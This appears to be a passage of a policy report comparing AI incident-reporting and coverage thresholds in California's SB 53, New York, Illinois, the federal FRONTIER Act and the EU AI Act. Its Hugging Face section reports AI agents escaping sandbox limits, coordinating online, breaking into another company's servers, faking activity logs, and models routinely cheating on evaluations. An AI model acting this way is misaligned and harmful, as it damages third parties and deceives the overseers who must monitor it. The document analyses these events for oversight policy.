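The Hawley–Murphy bill may still have a much lower damage threshold, because it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under that act, a victim who sues over financial losses generally has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Victims can also qualify in other ways, such as by showing a physical injury or a threat to public safety. Unless the new bill changed this rule, a business with $4,000 in repair costs might have to rely on state law instead.

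SB 53's $1 billion threshold is 200,000 times as high as a $5,000 floor. Losses to several people over the year can also count together toward the $5,000, so many small attacks could reach it in total, whereas SB 53's single-incident rule would count each attack separately.

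## Which incidents must be reported, and what a harm requirement misses

Incident reporting is meant to reveal dangers before they cause a catastrophe, so it needs a much lower threshold than liability does. A court needs a loss to measure before it can award damages. But if developers only had to report very large losses, officials would mostly receive reports of disasters they already knew about from the news. The more useful reports are often about near misses, events that showed a serious danger but caused little or no harm.

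Writing a report is also less burdensome than paying damages or taking a model offline. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that duties this light can reasonably cover a wide range of events, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

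SB 53 imposes a light reporting duty and defines reportable incidents narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and California officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way.

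The law lists four kinds of incident. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from July and September 2025, show how the list changed shortly before the bill passed.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law | Actual harm required now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
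| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Reportable, with a casualty figure of more than 100 | Reportable, with a casualty figure of more than 50 | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Reportable only if the deception also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

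The harm threshold is sometimes low. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident even if the only harm is one person's broken arm. But financial loss does not count for this kind of incident, so if a runaway agent destroyed $900 million of data without injuring anyone, the incident would not qualify. The loss would also fall short of the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk.

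Theft is the clearest example of what the harm requirement misses. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the most capable model. The thieves could remove its safeguards and use it for years, but the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. Even then, the developer might never learn that the stolen model had contributed to the injury.

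### The amendments of September 2025

Legislators limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", one of the changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. The committee's September analysis gave no other reason for this change. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

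The amendments are dated 5 September, and the committee met six days later, on 11 September. The committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

The harm requirement is also hard to reconcile with the committee's explanation that, under the reporting system, harms would be "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". Requiring death or injury makes some sense for loss of control, because one injury can be an early sign of worse harm. It makes much less sense for stolen weights, because the theft itself is a sign that harm may follow.

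### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not yet know which model was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for the public. The models should have had no open access to the internet. The research model did most of the damage.

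The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck on these tasks got online and began searching for the answers. They shared what they found on an improvised message board, and some broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

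Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on. They gained nothing from it, because most already had the correct answers. They had wrongly concluded that the test would also check how they had found the answers.

The main dates were:

- Late May: An OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving messages for each other and had gained internet access they should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.
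- 11–13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 19 July: A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and by the next day it had connected its agents to the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own investigation on the same day.

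The known damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets its users share, but it had to rebuild some servers and replace credentials. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. No injuries were reported.

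OpenAI went public two days after its alert, before the 3 August deadline that SB 53 would have set if it had applied, so a wider law would not have brought news of the attack any sooner. A wider law could have made more difference after the unexpected internet access in May. If developers had to report a loss of control that caused no harm, OpenAI's report on that incident would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack. Officials might also have missed its importance, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write it down and decide how serious it was.

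Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI also controlled what outsiders could examine. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood agreed to look only at an 18-day period beginning in late June and not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. It clearly did not fit three of the four kinds of reportable incident, since nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception category applied, and Arnold and Llerena examine each of its conditions.

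The first is that the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden what they were doing or had simply tried everything they could. The evidence of deception is now stronger, because Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. That detail from the investigation came out more than two weeks after Snow spoke.

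The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met this condition. The law excludes such tests only for this category of incident, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

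The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat, and that stealing test answers falls far short of causing mass casualties. But an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the causes in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and this was a small example of one. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It already knew its models were good at hacking, but it had now seen them attack an outside company without being told to.

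One can reasonably argue that OpenAI should have reported the incident, but a cautious official could easily disagree. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, also concludes that the incident probably fell below the thresholds in all three states. The deeper problem, as Arnold and Llerena argue, is that nobody can tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the kind of information a report is supposed to provide. A developer that doesn't want to report an incident can privately decide that it fails to meet one of them.

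Under the July 2025 draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack on two grounds. The cost of rebuilding Hugging Face's servers looks like damage to rights in money or property, and the faked logs would have been reportable without having to show catastrophic risk. The September amendments removed both grounds.

The hack was one of several incidents that SB 53 did not cover, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

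### The push to widen the law

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was strong, although he did not consider the work finished. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local.

He is probably right. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if it caused no actual harm. A model acting autonomously without a user's request counted as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but the model would not have needed to deceive anyone for the incident to count.

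On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

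A developer can report only what it notices, and OpenAI's proposal would help with that. But the proposal defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. In July the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an incident confined to the company's own systems would seem to fall outside the proposal. Monitoring would also be of little use to the state unless developers had to report what they found.

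OpenAI's request for more regulation attracted some suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said monitoring requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for them, though he also thought such safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The concern about smaller companies is reasonable, since OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That concern applies much less to reporting, because a developer that already knows about an incident can describe it at very little cost.

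Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was critical of OpenAI's conduct while SB 53 was before the legislature, welcomed the specific request. He wrote that policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, so it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. A governor's order can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, which is set by statute.

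Each year from 2027, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of an incident. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

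### Federal and European rules

The federal FRONTIER Act would set stricter incident-reporting rules than the state laws it would displace. Three of its four reporting triggers require no realised harm, and developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Federal preemption would therefore broaden the duty to report incidents, although its critics usually assume that it would weaken safety rules.

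The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
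- serious harm to property or the environment

There is no minimum dollar figure or number of casualties for reporting. If someone died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot that contributed to the death, the developer might have to report it in Europe. The same death would probably not be reportable in California unless the developer had lost control of the model.

The drawback of this flexibility is that "serious" is vague. A developer whose model causes $5 million of damage would have to decide for itself whether that was serious harm to property. A vague trigger is less of a problem for reporting than it would be for a large penalty, because an unsure developer can send a report with little effort.

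The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

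Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The cybersecurity category is the most important difference from SB 53, because stolen weights count even if nobody is injured.

Apart from that category, the European rules still mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. Their harm threshold is far below $1 billion, which is an improvement, but a lower threshold does not by itself cover near misses. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. OpenAI's research model was never for sale, so the company could argue that much of what happened in July was outside the Act.

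### The case against a low trigger

The most practical objection to a low reporting threshold is that officials would receive too many reports. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one routine evaluation that began in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond what the test allowed, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. If a developer ran 50 evaluations like that in a year and had to report every event separately, it would send 950 reports, and staff at Cal OES could easily miss a serious incident among them.

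Lawmakers could deal with this by sorting incidents by severity. A developer might have three days to report that an agent had entered another company's systems, but only have to send a count of the attempts its safeguards blocked every few months. In California, developers could include these counts in the summaries that SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES, normally every three months, on their assessments of the risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to adjust the categories, so that developers could stop reporting a type of event once experts understood it well.

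The volume objection is hard to judge from experience because California has not yet had to publish any figures. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report to the legislature and the governor each year, using anonymised and combined data. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first official total is zero, it could mean either that nothing dangerous happened or that the definition excluded every dangerous incident.

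Companies also worry about confidentiality. A useful report might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a leak could help criminals exploit it. Reporting during an emergency may also take up time the developer needs to deal with it. One answer is to require a brief notice at first and the details after the developer has fixed the problem.

SB 53 already requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. But too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of reporting, because a warning about a hacking technique is of little use to a power company if a state agency keeps it confidential. Arnold and Llerena criticise rules in some states that limit what agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI.

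A third objection is that near misses may be poor evidence about catastrophes. If an agent cheats on a coding test, we may learn very little about whether a model would help build a weapon. Reporting could also make developers less careful, because a company that looks hard for problems will find more of them and seem more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look. This objection is the hardest to answer, but minimum monitoring standards would help, since every developer would then have to look, and so would some protection for companies that report promptly.

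### What aviation did about near misses

Aviation has dealt with several of these problems. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

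The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send it confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator that can punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally will not penalise someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

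The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so an agency can manage a high volume if it has the staff to sort through them. It works alongside compulsory reporting. Aircraft operators must notify federal investigators immediately of certain dangerous events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely.

AI regulators would find near misses harder to interpret than aviation investigators do. Aviation investigators have studied thousands of crashes, so they have a good idea of which mistakes tend to come before one. There has been no AI catastrophe to compare with, so an official reading about an agent's strange behaviour would have to guess how much it mattered. That is a reason to collect more detail about each event, especially what stopped it from getting worse.

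The anonymity would also be difficult to copy. A report about a tired pilot could have come from thousands of people, but only a few companies train frontier models, so even a short description of an incident might identify the developer. Protection from penalties would be easier to copy. California could, for example, promise not to use a report filed promptly as evidence for a fine, while still allowing anyone harmed by the incident to sue.

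## Which models and developers are covered: compute, cost, revenue and spending

These laws require a developer to report an incident, however serious, only if one of its models has passed the coverage threshold. That threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute in the US laws and most of the bills, and 10^25 in the EU. Some laws and bills add a test based on the model's cost or the developer's revenue or spending, which makes a large difference to which companies have duties.

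### Estimating training compute

Training compute depends mainly on how many parameters a model has (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it processes. A standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

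For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but 36% of the US threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, was about this size. A developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

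Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

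Outsiders who don't know these numbers can estimate compute from the hardware instead. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a typical training run achieves perhaps 40% of that, or about 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per chip per hour. At that rate, the 400-billion-parameter model would take 25 million chip-hours, or about 104 days on 10,000 chips.

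### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) counts the compute from both, as well as from any other material modification. New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same wording, which also appears in the FRONTIER Act.

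Reinforcement learning can add a lot to the total. Each token the model generates while attempting a task takes about two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes about six more. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated and trained on 21 trillion tokens, this would add 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to just over the US threshold of 10^26, without making the model any bigger.

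The recitals of the EU's AI Act include "synthetic data generation" in the compute total, but the US texts don't mention the compute a developer uses to generate training data with a different model.

Deciding who counts as the developer is harder when one company modifies another's model. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A start-up that downloads a model above 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars is therefore probably not a frontier developer. A sentence in one draft of Illinois's SB 315 made this explicit by applying the definition separately to anyone who modified someone else's model, but the version the Senate passed left it out, according to the Illinois General Assembly's texts.

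SB 53's approach may leave a gap when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it, and another uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither company used more than 10^26, so arguably neither is a frontier developer. The original model would already be above the EU's threshold. The second company would have duties there as well, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

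SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI laws. The dollar condition would rarely have mattered, because that much fine-tuning costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. The price would have to fall below 48 cents per chip-hour before the condition excluded anyone.

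SB 1047 generally left the original developer responsible for modified copies that fell below this threshold. But its definition of a fine-tuned copy also mentioned a cost above $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded copies fine-tuned for less, so nobody would have had duties for them.

### The thresholds compared

New York's coverage rules have changed most. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original RAISE Act applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Accredited colleges were exempt when doing academic research, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

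Lawmakers then replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes this change as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

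The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms that the Act's compute threshold is also 10^26 operations and explains that each tier includes all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Law or bill | Which models | Further test for developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP **and** more than $100 million in compute; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP **and** more than $10 million | None |
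| SB 3444 | More than 10^26 FLOP **or** more than $100 million in compute | None |
| RAISE Act as passed | More than 10^26 FLOP **and** more than $100 million in compute; or some models distilled from one of these | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended and SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
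| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Large: more than $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: more than $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None |

SB 53 and the laws that copied it cover only general-purpose models. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and SB 3444 refer simply to artificial intelligence models, so they could have covered a very large model that only forecasts the weather.

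### Why "and" differs from "or"

SB 1047 and SB 3444 use the same two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. SB 1047 required a model to pass both, while SB 3444 requires only one. Because the same amount of computing costs less as chips improve, a model could pass the FLOP threshold for less than $100 million, and only SB 3444 would cover it.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. It costs about $139 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour and $69 million at $1. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to comply in the first case but not in the second, even if it trained the same model. The cost reaches the bill's $100 million threshold at a rental price of $1.44 an hour.

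| Price per chip-hour | Cost of a 10^26 run | Smallest run covered by an "and" test | Smallest run covered by an "or" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 10^26 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

When the rental price of chips is below $1.44, the dollar figure determines coverage under an "and" test, and the law covers fewer models each time the price drops. Under an "or" test, the compute figure determines coverage below that price, so models above 10^26 operations stay covered however far the price falls. More efficient chips have the same effect as lower rental prices. Both tests also count an operation on a short, imprecise number the same as one on a long number, although chips can do the short ones faster and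 more cheaply.

SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million threshold for inflation, widening the gap further. At 2.5% a year, the threshold would reach $128 million after ten years, while the cost of a given training run would probably have fallen a lot.

There is a reasonable argument for an "and" test, which requires a model to meet both a compute and a cost threshold. If training a model at 10^26 FLOP becomes cheap enough for a university department, it may be a mistake for the law to treat the department like Google. The cost threshold would exempt small developers without new legislation. But it would do so because their models had become cheaper to train, which has no clear connection with whether the models are safe.

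SB 1047 required developers to calculate the cost of training from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company with its own data centre couldn't report a lower cost because it already owned the chips. Illinois's SB 3444 refers only to a model's "compute cost" and doesn't specify whose prices to use, or whether the cost of running the finished model counts along with the cost of training it.

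SB 3444 would shield developers from liability, so its wider test would benefit them. At $4 per chip-hour, a model slightly larger than the 400-billion-parameter example would meet the cost threshold, and its developer could then seek immunity for a catastrophe the model caused.

### The rich lab with no revenue

An earlier version of SB 53 had no revenue test. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

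Revenue is money from customers, not investors. A laboratory could raise $5 billion, train one of the most powerful models in the world and use it only for its own research, and it would have no revenue. Investors will support a company like this. They valued Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product on sale.

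If such a laboratory passed 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer in California but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to publish a safety plan. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine the laboratory under the act even if it failed to report an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 also limits its main penalties to large developers.

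The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the June 2026 federal draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. This would have been a further step in the wrong direction, because a laboratory without customers would have had no frontier-developer duties, whatever it trained.

The FRONTIER Act fixes this by removing the revenue floor from the lowest tier, so any developer above 10^26 FLOP has to publish transparency reports and report incidents. For the higher tiers, it also adds a test based on what developers spend on AI.

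The spending test covers what a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. A company cannot avoid it through accounting choices, such as spreading the cost of a data centre over several years. The test may still be hard to apply to equipment with more than one use. If a company spends $2 billion on chips and uses half of them to train models and half to answer customers' questions, it could argue that only $1 billion counts.

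Spending is a better measure for a young company, but the higher tiers also require revenue. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it spent billions more on computing. If it earned $51 million over three years, perhaps from a few consulting contracts, it would become a large developer and have to publish a safety plan. Congress could fix this by removing the revenue condition from the large tier.

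The effect is clearer with three imaginary companies, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP:

| Company | Revenue per year | AI spending over three years | Large under SB 53? | FRONTIER Act tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with no product | $0 | $5 billion | No | Lowest |
| Young company with a popular chatbot | $300 million | $4 billion | No | Large |
| Supermarket chain with one big model | $50 billion | $300 million | Yes | Lowest |

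The supermarket chain counts as large in California because SB 53 includes revenue from groceries. It might well be able to afford a safety plan, but it does much less AI work than the other two companies. The test in New York's original RAISE Act might have covered all three, since each could easily have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before New York changed its test, noted that the two states' definitions could cover different groups of companies.

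California and the FRONTIER Act also measure revenue over different periods. California uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales took off in February 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would use the previous 36 months and repeat the calculation every month. Its $50 million threshold applies to the whole period, which averages about $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million.

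All the revenue tests include affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Otherwise a technology giant could avoid the tests by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. The FRONTIER Act's definition may contain a drafting error. In the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an affiliate is a company that controls another "through an intermediary" or is under that kind of control. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. Courts would probably try to avoid that result, but California's wording, which covers control "directly or indirectly", is safer.

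### How many models and companies are covered?

Nobody has a complete list of the models covered by compute thresholds, because most leading developers stopped publishing their training compute several years ago. Outsiders estimate it from hardware, prices and the models' performance.

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that there would be 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. If the number grew from Epoch's count to that range at a constant percentage rate, there would be roughly 50 to 80 by the end of 2026.

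The forecast for the 10^26 threshold was 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028. Only a few models had passed it by mid-2025. Starting from three models, the same calculation gives 10 to 16 by the end of 2026, which looks too low. If five companies each trained three new models above the threshold this year, they would add 15. A total between 15 and 40 seems more likely, and it could be higher if every fine-tuned version counts as a separate model.

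SB 3444's threshold would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Wired* reporting cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A few other companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, have the money and chips for a training run large enough to reach it.

| Threshold | Models by late 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
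| EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP) | 50–80 | 10–20 |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 and FRONTIER Act, lowest tier (10^26 FLOP) | 15–40 | 6–12 |
| SB 53's revenue test | Not applicable | 5–8 |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Not applicable | 5–10 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Not applicable | About 5 |

The company counts are rough guesses. For SB 53's revenue test, the lower count includes only the five companies that *Wired* named, and the higher one adds Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba. The estimates for the FRONTIER Act are consistent with its sponsors' aims. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Franklin said the bill focused on a "handful of companies" and credited its spending test for that focus.

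So few companies develop frontier models that covering or excluding one can matter more than changing the wording of the duties. The revenue test in SB 53 currently excludes perhaps one to four frontier developers. This is a serious weakness if one of them is a secretive laboratory with a very capable model, but it hardly matters if they all make ordinary business software.

### Who can change the thresholds

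A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because more developers can afford to reach it, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so there is a case for lowering it too. Laws differ considerably in the powers they give officials to respond.

Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have set new compute thresholds by 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency could have raised or lowered the thresholds but could not have changed the dollar figures.

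That restriction could have made the power to lower the threshold useless. Suppose chips cost $1 an hour, so that $100 million pays for 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but the law also required a model to meet the $100 million cost threshold, which would still have excluded every model trained with less than 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would have worked as intended.

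An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, who could have redefined "large developer" by regulation. But if the attorney general concluded that poorer developers, or developers well behind the leaders, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal rather than add them by regulation. Legislators removed the power before the bill passed.

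Under the final law, only the legislature can change the thresholds. In its annual recommendations, the Department of Technology can propose raising or lowering the compute threshold, the revenue threshold or both. It must consider matching any federal definition if doing so is consistent with the law's purposes. New York and Illinois also provide for annual reports that may recommend changes, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

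The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the decision. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The under secretary can raise the compute threshold above 10^26 FLOP but cannot lower it below that, which fits badly with the bill's instructions. The under secretary must choose thresholds that include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If those advances made models below 10^26 FLOP dangerous, the under secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

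The best argument for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it is that a lower threshold imposes duties on companies that Congress chose to leave out, and elected lawmakers should make that choice. Allowing only increases would also stop an ambitious official from gradually extending a law for five companies to 500. These concerns are reasonable, but Congress could address them by setting a minimum, such as 10^25 FLOP, or by requiring its own approval for any reduction. Under an increase-only rule, any reduction would require a new statute, which could take years to pass.

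The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months. It can also designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP. These powers make the EU approach more flexible than any of the US ones.

A law could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. The number would stay fairly steady without anyone updating the law. But a rival's secret training run could change a developer's status, and the developer would have no way of predicting it.

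### The case for measuring size

California's SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Lawmakers rely heavily on compute for these reasons, even though it is an imperfect guide to danger.

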